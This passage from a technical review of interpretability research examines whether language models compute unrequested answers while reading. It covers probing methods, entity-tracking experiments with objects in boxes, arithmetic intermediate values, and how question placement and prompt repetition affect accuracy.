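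The mark that matters is attached to the object, whichever box it is in, so Tang and colleagues predicted some odd mistakes. When the hat was in Box 3 and the text said to remove it from Box 0, which had no hat, CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. When two boxes each held a pill and one was removed, CodeLlama also left out the other pill in 56% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. When an object was removed and then put in another box, CodeLlama left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B only 1%. Cancelling the mark brought the object back in most of the failures of the first two kinds.

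A model that kept an up-to-date list for each box shouldn't make these mistakes. They are probably the study's best evidence against such a list, because they don't depend on where the researchers placed the probes or how they scored them. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B, which made fewer mistakes and almost none of the third kind.

The causal mask helps explain why it is hard for a model to keep a running account. Once the model has processed the sentence that first describes Box 1, its states there can't change, so it would have to copy the full contents forward each time something moved. Some early positive results came from models without this restriction. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* describes probes on BART and T5, whose encoders read in both directions. One probe recovered the final contents of a beaker from the tokens that gave its initial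 contents, which would be impossible in a model that reads only from left to right. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) questioned whether such probes were conclusive, because tests of models' predictions suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

### Stated facts and changing stories

Models do better when nothing in the text changes. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) extracted whole facts from a 13-billion-parameter model as it read texts giving the country, job and favourite food of two people. There are too many possible facts to train a probe for each one, so they trained probes for the parts, such as names and countries, then worked out which parts belonged together.

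To do this, they relied on an earlier finding that the state at a word has roughly two components:

state = content + binding

In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the states at "Alice" and "Laos" have matching binding components, as do the states at "Bob" and "Peru". The method finds "Laos" with the country probe and assigns it to the name whose binding component matches best. When Feng and colleagues swapped the binding components of two people, using 50 of the state's 5,120 dimensions, the model's answers swapped too, so the model uses this information. In a text with three people, the method had trouble telling the second and third apart.

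The researchers trained the probes only on sentences made from simple templates, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each fact. The table gives the share of texts with all six facts right and the average overlap, which is the number of facts in both the true and recovered lists divided by the number in either.

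| Texts | Probes, all right | Model's answers, all right | Probes, overlap | Model's answers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Guessing would score close to zero on both measures. When the prompt began with "Always answer the opposite", the model got all six facts right for only 7% of the template texts, but the probes still got all six right for 98%. Waldis and colleagues similarly found that an instruction changes what a model writes far more than it changes the model's internal states at the text. In both cases, the model seems to process the text in much the same way whatever it has to do with it afterwards.

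But these texts state every fact outright, so the model only has to keep track of who each one is about. Applied to the ticket sentence, the probes would recover that the 14 belongs to the morning and the 23 to the afternoon, but they wouldn't test for the sum, 37.

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and then walks to the garden, the reader has to combine the two facts to know that the football is now in the garden. Liu took the state of Qwen2.5-7B at the full stop of every sentence and tried to recover from it where each object was then. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time and almost never got a whole story right.

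A more elaborate decoder was right 98.1% of the time. It estimates where each person is and who holds each object, using what it has learned about how these change from one sentence to the next. It then applies a fixed rule: a held object is wherever its holder is, and an object nobody holds stays where it was. At first, this looks like strong evidence that the model tracks the whole scene.

Liu then repeated the test, giving the decoder only the input embeddings of each sentence, which are the vectors for its words before any layer has run. The decoder was 98.5% accurate, so it can follow the story on its own, and its success is no evidence that the language model does. A small nonlinear probe, without help from neighbouring sentences, identified who held an object 74.6% of the time and where a person was 50.9% of the time. Those figures better indicate how much can be read from a single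 state, though some correct answers may come from guessing common values such as "unknown".

### Does usefulness for the next word explain the difference?

The results may differ because plausibility helps a model predict what comes next, while the full contents of seven boxes rarely help. A text with one grammatical mistake or false claim is more likely to contain another.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to expect this for truth. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of the events mentioned were described as definitely not having happened. Two such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects the first one can therefore predict later ones better.

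They then worked out the benefit in an artificial language. Each text contains two statements, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. With probability ρ, both are true, and otherwise a random answer replaces each of the correct ones. If there are many possible answers, a random one is almost never right by accident, so the second answer reveals whether the text is true. A model that has already learned this from the first statement avoids that surprise, and its loss falls by

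−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are true. Small transformers trained on such texts first memorized the facts and later began to represent true and false statements differently.

Ravfogel and colleagues think the model judges a statement by comparing the answer it predicted with the one that appears. This seems to take little extra work, since the model has to make the prediction anyway. In their simplest model, a distinction between true and false statements emerged even when every training text was true, so the distinction could not have helped predict later words. Usefulness for prediction may therefore not be the only reason it emerges.

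The same reasoning suggests that a complete record of the boxes would help very little in predicting the text. In the texts used by Tang and colleagues, the next change could involve any box, and knowing the contents of all seven only rules out a few impossible moves. In Othello, by contrast, the state of the board determines which moves can come next, and probes recover the relevant squares well from the model that Rofin and colleagues studied. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, also found that models are selective. When a model had to move objects between containers to reach a goal, fine-tuning and more advanced pre-training strengthened its tendency to keep what mattered for the goal rather than a complete picture of the scene. However, the model in that task had the goal from the start.

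Waldis and colleagues found that world knowledge was harder to read from a text's tokens than grammar or belief tracking. Usefulness for prediction does not fully explain this, because it should make the plausibility of a text about the world one of the easiest judgements to read. The result for belief tracking is more surprising than the one for grammar, because belief tracking requires the model to follow where an object has gone, which the box studies suggest models do not do in advance.

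The banana story suggests an answer, because its last sentence gives the banana's location. "The banana is in the" therefore has the same effect as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, the model needs the location to predict the next word and can get it from the earlier sentences. When the next word is "red" instead of "green", a probe can detect the mismatch. The model could do all this without having tracked the banana beforehand.

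In all five judgements, the text contains the thing to be judged, such as a verb form, a family relationship or the location of a banana, so the model doesn't have to produce a result that the text doesn't mention. The studies may therefore differ mainly because one tests whether a model checks what it reads and the other tests whether it derives something new. A model could notice at once that "They sold 38 tickets in total" is wrong, yet never work out that the total is 37 if the text doesn't mention a total.

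Tang and colleagues suggest another reason for the result with the boxes: the text names every object whenever it moves. The model can look up the names later, so it loses little by waiting. The break-even rule also favors waiting, even if knowing the contents of the boxes helped somewhat to predict the next word.

Researchers could separate these explanations with one set of box stories. Half the stories would end with a claim about a box, such as "Box 1 contains the watch", and half of these claims would be true. The other stories would end without a claim. If probes could distinguish true claims from false ones at the last full stop but could not recover the contents when there was no claim, the difference between checking and deriving would explain most of the conflict. To test whether usefulness also matters, researchers could train some small models on stories where false claims come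 in clusters and others on stories where they are scattered at random. If it does, the models trained on the clustered stories should distinguish true claims from false ones more clearly.

### How many unasked questions does a model answer?

No study seems to have measured how often models compute answers to unasked questions across a broad sample of texts and questions. The existing results cover five judgements, the contents of some boxes, the locations of a few objects and simple facts about two people. Researchers chose these because they could generate texts with known answers, so averaging the results wouldn't give a general rate.

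Probes are poorly suited to measuring how much a model computes before a question arrives. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even the method of Feng and colleagues is far from open-ended, since it can't find a proposition that nobody anticipated. For example, a probe trained to detect the total of two sales figures will not reveal that the model has instead worked out which part of the day was busier.

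There is also the problem of which questions to count. The ticket sentence has an unlimited number of possible questions, and a model will have answered almost none of them. A more useful measure would weight each question by how likely someone is to ask it:

rate = sum of p(q) × c(q) ÷ sum of p(q)

Here p(q) is the probability of question q after the text, and c(q) is 1 if the model has already computed the answer and 0 if not. Lin and colleagues have shown how to do part of the work of estimating p(q), using one language model to write likely questions about a text and another to estimate how predictable a question is. Waldis and colleagues found that 100 to 200 labelled examples were enough for their probes to give stable results. At 200 examples each, a thousand types of question would need 200,000 labelled texts, which is a large but feasible project. Deciding when c(q) is 1 would be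 harder, because a probe can succeed even when the model hasn't computed the answer.

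## Telling a computed answer from its stored ingredients

A successful probe doesn't show that a model has computed a total, because a linear probe can do addition itself. Suppose the state at the full stop of the ticket sentence holds the morning figure x and the afternoon figure y, in a form where larger numbers give larger values. A probe can then score every possible total s with

score(s) = s·x + s·y − s²/2

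and choose the highest. With 14 and 23, the total 37 scores 684.5, while 36 and 38 both score 684. The score always peaks at x + y, because it equals a constant minus half the squared distance between s and x + y. Each score is a weighted sum plus a fixed number, which is exactly what a linear probe calculates.

Testing the probe on new pairs of numbers can show that it hasn't memorized the answers, but not whether it is adding the numbers itself. A second probe could get the difference, 9, from the same state in the same way. A researcher might then conclude that the model had computed both the sum and the difference when it had computed neither. Studies of human readers have the same problem when the test itself prompts readers to make the inference being studied.

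A failed probe doesn't prove that the total is absent, either. The total may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or its signal may be too weak to distinguish from everything else in the state.

### Control tasks

The usual check on a probe is a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears, so that a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. They defined

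selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tests probes that identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, the probe has to learn labels assigned to words at random. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, since it learned random labels almost as well.

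A control task helps only if it preserves the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than that control.

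Arbitrary labels don't test whether the probe itself added the numbers to get the ticket total. A linear probe can easily add two numbers it can read from the model but would struggle to learn a random label for every pair, so it would look selective even if the model had done no arithmetic. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection, that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer.

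### When models work out intermediate values

In the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the sub-answer is B = 5 and the answer is A = 6. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed once a probe can read it with more than 90% accuracy. On such problems, their probes on Qwen2.5-7B read the sub-answer 51% of the time and the answer 18% of the time before the model began its written reasoning. Both figures rose to at least 97% once it was writing. Replacing the model's states at the problem statement had little effect on its final answer, but replacing those at the written steps often changed it. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models work out sub-answers while writing the reasoning, not while reading the problem.

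The 18% is probably guesswork. Five of the nine models tested gave exactly 17.8%, as would happen if the probes always chose the most common answer. The 51% is harder to interpret, because the probe could have worked out B from the 2 and the 3. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, as in the 7-billion-parameter model, the probes read sub-answers about as often when the question needed them (63%) as when it didn't (64%).

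The last number in B's equation is at a context position, so the model would have to compute B there before the question appears. However, three worked examples have already shown what kind of question to expect.

### A copied digit that probes miss

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests whether a failed probe shows that a value is absent. It uses a value that the model only has to copy, the last digit of a number in a school mathematics problem. Merin made ten versions of each problem that differed only in that digit, for example with the number of morning tickets running from 10 to 19. Any difference between the model's ten states at the end of the prompt must come from the digit. Subtracting the average of the ten states from each one removes what they share, such as the subject of the problem, and Merin can then probe what is left for the digit.

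Merin compared this minimal-pair probe with a standard probe, which takes one prompt at a time, on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Ouro, which can run through its layers up to four times. On problems with new wording, the minimal-pair probe identified the digit correctly 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and at least 92% of the time in the fourth. The standard probe was right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with about 45,000 training questions, the best standard probe reached only 52%.

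The digit is hard to read because changing it moves the state only slightly, while differences between problems move the state much further in the same directions. When prompts differ only in their numbers, as with "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe reads both numbers at least 96% of the time. A test using thousands of copies of the ticket sentence should therefore avoid this difficulty. Tests on more varied texts, perhaps including the stories about objects in boxes, may still face it. Merin showed the gap only for copied digits, so it's unclear how well it applies to values a language model computes.

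The minimal pairs also showed that Ouro-1.4B's state at the end of the prompt held readable traces of a number, and even a colour word, from an irrelevant added sentence. The ingredients of a computed value probably leave traces too, so a probe that successfully predicts the value may be reading its ingredients instead.

### From copies to a computed value

To test whether a model has computed a value, Merin varies both numbers together and keeps the rest of the text fixed. Merin also trains the same probe on a simple encoding of the two digits, without any language model. The accuracy of this second probe is the copy ceiling, the highest accuracy possible from copies of the digits alone.

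This works only if a linear probe can't compute the target from copies of the ingredients. The full total doesn't qualify, because the scoring formula above can compute it from those copies. The last digit of the total is a better target because it returns to 0 at every multiple of ten. For bare additions in Ouro-1.4B, the copy ceiling for this digit was 10%, the same as guessing, while a probe on the model's state just before the answer reached 71%.

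A result above the ceiling shows that the model has combined the numbers, but not that it has added them. In another study of bare additions, Merin used the remainder after division by five instead of the last digit. The result for the difference between the two numbers was 46 percentage points above its ceiling, while the result for the sum was 37 points above, even though the task was to compute the sum. A neural network mixes its inputs in ways that can make many combinations readable at once.

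The operation swap is meant to separate such mixing from arithmetic. Merin writes pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". After removing what copies of the separate numbers explain, Merin groups the states by the sum and measures how much of the remaining variation lies between the groups. This is the sum's share, and the difference's share is the same quantity for groups based on the difference. Then

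- D₊ = sum's share − difference's share, on problems that add
- D₋ = difference's share − sum's share, on problems that subtract
- I = (D₊ + D₋) ÷ 2

A bias towards differences on every problem raises D₋ and lowers D₊ by the same amount, so it doesn't change I. Merin calculated I for Ouro-1.4B on word problems with the answer a + b − c or a − b − c, where the model never writes the result of the first step, a + b or a − b. Just before the last digit of the answer, the sum's share was 0.006 and the difference's was 0.004 when the first step was addition. When it was subtraction, the shares were 0.001 and 0.008. D₊ is therefore 0.002, D₋ is 0.007 and I is 0.0045.

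Merin judges whether I is large enough by dividing it by the average share of the value that each problem needs. Here that average is 0.007, so the ratio is about 0.64. Merin tested 420 sets of synthetic states, which contained copies of the numbers and a generic mixture of them but no sum or difference as such. The highest ratio among these was 0.19, which Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to set a threshold of 0.30. Ouro's ratio exceeds this threshold, but that doesn't prove that Ouro worked out a + b first. The last digit of a + b is the same as the last digit of the answer plus c, so a model that had the answer and a copy of c would give the same result.

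The final test, which Merin calls a clamp, replaces only the part of the state that represents the candidate value, using the same part from another problem. Merin first removes any overlap with the copied numbers, because replacing "the sum" could otherwise also replace the 14 or the 23. The value counts as used if the clamp changes the answer as predicted at least 10 percentage points more often than a replacement in random directions does. It counts as unused if the difference is reliably below 2 points, and anything in between is unresolved. For Ouro's intermediate, the clamp changed the answer as predicted in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, so Merin leaves its use unresolved.

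### Checking the tests where the answer is known

The first version of the operation swap compared how accurately probes read the sum and the difference. Merin tried it one token before Qwen2.5-7B writes a sub-answer. The model gets this sub-answer right 91% of the time, so it must have computed it by then, but the test failed to detect it. Probes at that token could read even random functions of the two numbers with at least 99% accuracy, so the sum could hardly score higher. This can happen when a model has a separate code for each pair of numbers, because probes can then read any function of the pair.

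Merin changed the test to use shares of variation instead of accuracy, and finalized the new version before trying it on fresh cases. It detected values that Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were about to write. It gave no false positives in 420 new sets of synthetic states, but later gave one in another 270. Merin chose Mistral to replace a smaller Qwen model after seeing that model fall just short of the accuracy Merin required.

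The clamp also passed its first checks. Replacing the sub-answer just before Qwen wrote it made the model write the other problem's sub-answer in 61% of pairs, while using random directions never did. But these checks are easy to pass, because the sub-answer is the next thing the model writes.

A harder case is an intermediate value that the model uses but never writes. For example, a model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by first identifying Stevie Wonder. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence that LLaMA-2 models recall the intermediate person or thing in such prompts, but weaker evidence that they use it.

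Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that asked for the capital of the country containing a named city. At the last token of the city's name, replacing only the part of the state that represents the country changed the answer to the substituted country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, the country could be read 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But clamping the country's representation there never changed the answer, and replacing the whole state had almost no effect up to layer 20. A probe there would have found the right country even though the model wasn't using it at that position.

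Merin also trained five small transformers to compute a value and use it eight tokens later without writing it out. The clamp detected the value in all five, at the position where a separate search had located it. The operation swap also gave positive results at that position, but it did so at positions where the value was readable but unused as well. A positive swap result is therefore evidence that a value is present, but not that it affects the output.

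A clamp can miss a value that matters only later in the answer. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) examines a code for numbers in a model that writes its answers one digit at a time. Replacing only this code with the one from another problem produced that problem's full answer in just 3% to 6% of cases, even though the code influences the digits after the first.

### What remains of the dispute

Merin applied these tests to Qwen2.5-7B on the problems that Kudo and colleagues used. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a standard probe read the sub-answer 64% of the time, somewhat more often than theirs had. The model's states also combined the numbers beyond the copy ceiling, including at the end of the sub-answer's equation, before the question. Both results suggest that the model had already begun to compute the sub-answer, but the operation swap was unclear because the states favoured the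 difference whether the equation added or subtracted.

Merin then tested what the model takes from the end of that equation, using a shorter format in which the reasoning doesn't repeat the equation. Replacing the whole state there made the model write the other problem's sub-answer in 96% of pairs, and replacing only the copied digit's part of the state did so just as often. Replacing only the sub-answer's part did so in 30% of pairs, and in 2% once Merin removed its overlap with the copied digit's part. So in the example, the model mostly takes the 3 from this position, not an already computed 5.

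For problems that the model answered directly, Merin devised a test that doesn't depend on finding the right part of the state. It uses pairs of problems with the same answer, such as these:

- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2
- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1

The answer to both problems is 6. If the model carries the sub-answer forward separately, replacing the states after the equation in the first problem with those from the second should make the model calculate 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both. Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between the equation and the token just before the answer, in every layer, and the model gave the predicted wrong answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. When Merin replaced the state at the number that differed, the model gave that answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

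This supports one claim by Kudo and colleagues, that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't carry the sub-answer forward on its own past the equation when it answers these problems directly. Their probes could not have shown this, because the probes also detect the sub-answer where the model doesn't use it.

Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carries forward a finished answer, so Merin repeated the test with pairs whose answers differed. The model gave the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, below the 10% that Merin required. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, so an answer may have begun to form there. When the model writes out its reasoning, the tests can't show whether it already has the sub-answer. The results also cover only one of the nine models and one type of problem.

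These results also mainly show whether the model uses a sub-answer, not whether it computes one. The end of the equation is the only one of these positions that comes before the question, and the evidence that it carried a sub-answer was weak, at 4% to 7% of pairs. The model may have computed the sub-answer there and then ignored it, which would still be unrequested computation.

### Readable values that the output does not use

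Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar gap in small transformers that they trained to find one digit of a number N in base B. The position D says which digit to report, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

⌊N ÷ B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is also 15. The three models they trained got 99.83% of new problems right on average.

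The formula suggests that a model would compute B^D first and then the quotient. Probes on the state at D explained all the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in the quotient. To test what the output positions read from D, Darade and Thorat replaced that information with the corresponding information from another problem. If the output used the quotient from D, changing N or B in the other problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output was therefore taking the requested digit's position from D, not the quotient. The model might still compute a quotient at the output positions, but Darade and Thorat did not fully analyse those positions.

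Probes could read some of these intermediate values nearly as well before training as after it. An untrained network can't have learned the formula, but a linear model given only N, B and D predicted the values much less well, so the random network must have mixed its inputs in a way that helped the probes. Any claim that a language model has computed a total should therefore include a comparison with an untrained copy of the model, as well as with copied numbers.

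### Adapting the tests to questions nobody has asked

Unlike the problems in these experiments, the ticket sentence doesn't specify what to calculate, so the sum and the difference are both possible answers and there is no operation to swap. The design below is a proposal for such cases. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have combined them.

Researchers would keep the wording of the ticket sentence fixed and vary the two numbers, from 10 to 19 for the morning and from 20 to 29 for the afternoon. This gives 100 versions, and the afternoon number is always larger. Researchers would repeat this with other stories. A few unrelated sentences would follow the numbers, and the question would come last. The causal mask prevents the question from affecting earlier states, so researchers can save those states once and try several questions on them.

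Researchers would vary how likely each question is instead of varying the operation. They could put worked examples before the story, with questions mostly about totals in one condition and mostly about differences in the other. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) shows that when a prompt mixes examples of several tasks, language models give appreciable probability to more than one of them, though not in exact proportion to the examples. Researchers should therefore measure the probability the model assigns to each question. They could use two question templates from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), which begin "What is the sum" and "What is the difference", and compare the model's probabilities for "sum" and "difference" after "What is the".

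The counterpart of the operation swap would be

J = ½ × [(sum's share − difference's share) when totals are likely + (difference's share − sum's share) when differences are likely]

A fixed preference for one result cancels out in J, as it does in I. If J is clearly positive, the model represents each result more strongly when it is more likely to need that result. The threshold for "clearly positive" would again come from synthetic states, including some where the examples change how the numbers mix without making the model compute anything.

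J could be zero even if the model always computes both results, so researchers must also compare each result with arbitrary functions of the two numbers. One such function could assign each pair of last digits a random label from 0 to 4, to match the five possible remainders. Others could be sums that nobody is likely to ask for, such as the morning figure plus twice the afternoon figure, because the way language models encode numbers makes some combinations easier to read than others. The analysis should also control for whether the last digits add up to ten or more, since the model could represent that without representing the total.

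If the sum and the difference both explain more than the arbitrary functions but J is near zero, the model probably computes both by default, as circuit sharing would predict. If neither does, the probes are most likely reading copies and generic mixtures.

To test use, researchers could take a second version of the story with 16 tickets in the morning and the same 23 in the afternoon. They would run the original story but replace its states from "23" up to the last token before the question with those from the second version. The state at "14" would stay as it was. Three questions would then help to identify what the model had carried forward:

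| What the model carries forward and uses | Total? | How many more in the afternoon? | How many in the morning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 37 | 9 | 14 |
| The total | 39 | 9 | 14 |
| The total and the difference | 39 | 7 | 14 |
| A copy of the morning figure | 39 | 7 | 16 |

The last two rows could be hard to tell apart. A model might use the copied 16 when it adds or subtracts but go back to the original 14 when asked about the morning. If the results match the third row, researchers would also need the clamp with copies removed. They should include a question that takes another step, such as how many of 40 seats stayed empty, since having the total ready should help more there, and let the model write the whole number, because an effect may appear only after the first digit.

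A negative result would mean little unless the same tests had succeeded in another case. Researchers could train small transformers that must carry a total across several sentences, then check that the tests detect a signal as faint as the one sought in the language model. In Merin's small transformers, a clamp that kept only about a third of a value's directions sometimes made a value the model used look unused.

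The worked examples are a weakness of this design, because a prompt with 19 questions about totals is almost a request for a total. Stories without examples would be a useful comparison, as would an even mix of questions. Another option, proposed earlier, is to train separate small models on different mixes of questions, with myopic versions for comparison, so that the prompt contains no hint.

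## How much the timing of the question matters

Researchers can look for advance computation by changing when a model gets the question, without examining its internal states. If the model has already computed the total, 37, by the end of the ticket sentence, it should answer "How many in total?" about as well when the question follows the sentence as when it comes first. Rereading the sentence after seeing the question should help little. If the model has stored only the 14 and the 23, putting the question first could help, because the model could then add the numbers as it reads them.

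Such tests avoid the problem of a probe doing the addition itself, and they work on commercial models whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. Their weakness is that moving a question changes more than when the model receives it.

### Question first or question last

Waldis and colleagues found that models did slightly better on yes-or-no judgements when the instruction came before the text (about 66% correct) than when it came after (63%). The order changed the answer for 23% of the texts, many more than the small difference in average accuracy suggests.

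Tests of reading comprehension show a larger difference in the opposite direction. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) compared putting the question before and after a short passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* made the same comparison on four multiple-choice tests, where the answer options moved with the question.

| Test | Request first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgements (Waldis and colleagues) | 66% | 63% |
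| Questions about passages (*It Is Not About What You Say*) | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| Multiple choice, 21 open models (*Lost in the Prompt Order*) | 54.5% | 69.3% |
| Multiple choice, Gemini 3 Flash (*Lost in the Prompt Order*) | 75.5% | 87.4% |

The same pattern can appear with long texts. In *LongReason* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well when the question came after the background material and struggled when the question came before it.

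Models probably do better with late questions because the causal mask hides the passage from any options that come before it, not because they prepare so well while reading. *Lost in the Prompt Order* supports this explanation with several experiments. With the options first, the 21 models did about as well without the passage as with it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, did only 2.3 points worse with the options first. The paper also cites the near-zero gap for BERT and similar models, but they scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so their results aren't good evidence for the explanation.

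Other explanations fit the results less well. If the main problem were unfamiliarity with the format, five worked examples in it should have largely solved the problem, but they added only 3.1 points. The models had not forgotten the options either, since they could repeat them correctly about 94% of the time in both orders.

The text-first models therefore seem to do much of their computation while processing the question and the options, when they can compare each option with the passage. High accuracy when the question follows the text is thus weak evidence of advance computation. The judgements that Waldis and colleagues used probably show a different pattern because a general instruction such as "is this grammatical?" has no details to match against the text.

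Putting the question before a long text can still help. *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025) asked models to tag relevant lines before answering. In one small test with 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-4o mini did best when the question came first.

### What a cost can and cannot show

Suppose a model has already answered a share c of the questions in a test. Let b be the accuracy it loses, on average, when one of the other questions comes late. Let d cover everything else that changes with the order, including the distance between question and answer, what each token can attend to, and how familiar the format is. Then

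observed cost of a late question = (1 − c) × b + d

If a model scores 3 points lower when the question comes late, it may have computed no answers in advance and lost 3 points because of the delay. It may also have computed 90% of the answers in advance and lost 30 points on the rest. Or it may have computed half in advance, lost 20 points on the rest, and gained 7 points overall because the instruction was close to the answer.

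If d is zero, any penalty shows that the model had not prepared every answer in a usable form, but it doesn't show how many it had prepared. A penalty of zero doesn't prove that the model had prepared any, because b is also zero when the model can work out the answer equally well after the question.

One way to reduce d is to keep the question at the end of every prompt and add a second copy at the start of some. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) did this with two tasks. The early copy made a large difference when models had to look up the value paired with a key in a long list, but little difference when they had to answer a question from several documents.

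The list states every value outright, so the models had nothing to derive in advance. The early copy of the question probably helped them mark or find the right entry. A late question can therefore hurt performance even when no calculation is needed, because the model has trouble retrieving something it has stored.

Another approach is to leave every word in place but block the text's attention to an early instruction. When Waldis and colleagues did this, their models' scores fell by 4 points on average. Distance can't explain the drop, since no words moved, but the models had never trained with such a block, and its unfamiliarity may have caused some of the drop.

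### Reading the text twice

Repeating the whole prompt lets a model read the text again after it has seen the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used five standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and two list tasks of their own. Three of the standard tests were multiple choice and ran in two orders, which made 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition improved results in 47 of them by a statistically significant amount and did not significantly worsen any.

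In the most striking result, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. It answered correctly 21.33% of the time after one reading and 97.33% after two. A model that numbered the names as it read them would only have to look up number 25. Flash-Lite apparently doesn't do this unasked, or not in a form it can use later.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to the same length as the repeated prompts. This didn't help, so a longer prompt isn't enough. But three copies often did much better than two on the list tasks, even though the question already comes before the second copy, so the third copy must help in some other way, perhaps by allowing more computation. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition led to 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties. The researchers think repetition made little difference here because written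 reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt.

Newer models can use extra tokens even when those tokens contain nothing worth rereading. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on arithmetic problems they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Some prompts contained ten copies of the problem, and others gave it once, followed by the numbers from 1 to 100.

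| Model | One copy | Ten copies | One copy and filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

Opus 4.5 gained almost as much from counting as from the extra copies, so most of its improvement probably comes from having more positions at which to compute. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 needed the copies to improve. The copies helped even though the instruction to solve the problem always came before the first one. The gains that Leviathan and colleagues found may likewise be partly due to something other than the question coming late.

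Follow-up work found smaller benefits. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that full repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that a small add-on network estimated would be hardest for the model to predict gave an average of 68.3%, so most of the benefit didn't require repeating the full text. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating only the question made no difference.

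Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, came closer to isolating the effect of knowing the question. They gave models an image and a question about it, and varied where a second copy of the image appeared. Across nine open models from three families, a second copy before the question raised scores by 0.4 points on average, and one after it raised them by 0.5. Repeating both the image and the question raised scores by 0.8.

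Putting the question before the second image changed how one of the models processed that image. When asked about the colour of a player's bib, the model shifted attention from the ball to that player. But this raised scores by only about 0.1 points on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an image copy placed after the question also separates the question from the answer. Ending both prompts with another copy of the question would remove that difference.

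Rereading should matter more for recurrent models, which have a memory of fixed size. When such a model reads a long biography, it can keep just the relevant fact if the question comes first, but it has to keep every fact that someone might ask about if the question comes last. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) found that repeating the text and question raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points across 16 small models, 14 of them recurrent. The other two were transformers, which keep a state for every token, and they still gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, so limited memory can't be the whole explanation.

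### Letting earlier words see later ones

Developers can also remove the causal mask within the prompt, so that the text's states can draw on a question that comes after the text, but the model must be trained for this. In *Token Prepending* (2024), switching on two-way attention in an already trained model cut its sentence similarity score from 76.86 to 43.70. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) reports that a model can learn to use two-way attention well with a few hours of fine-tuning.

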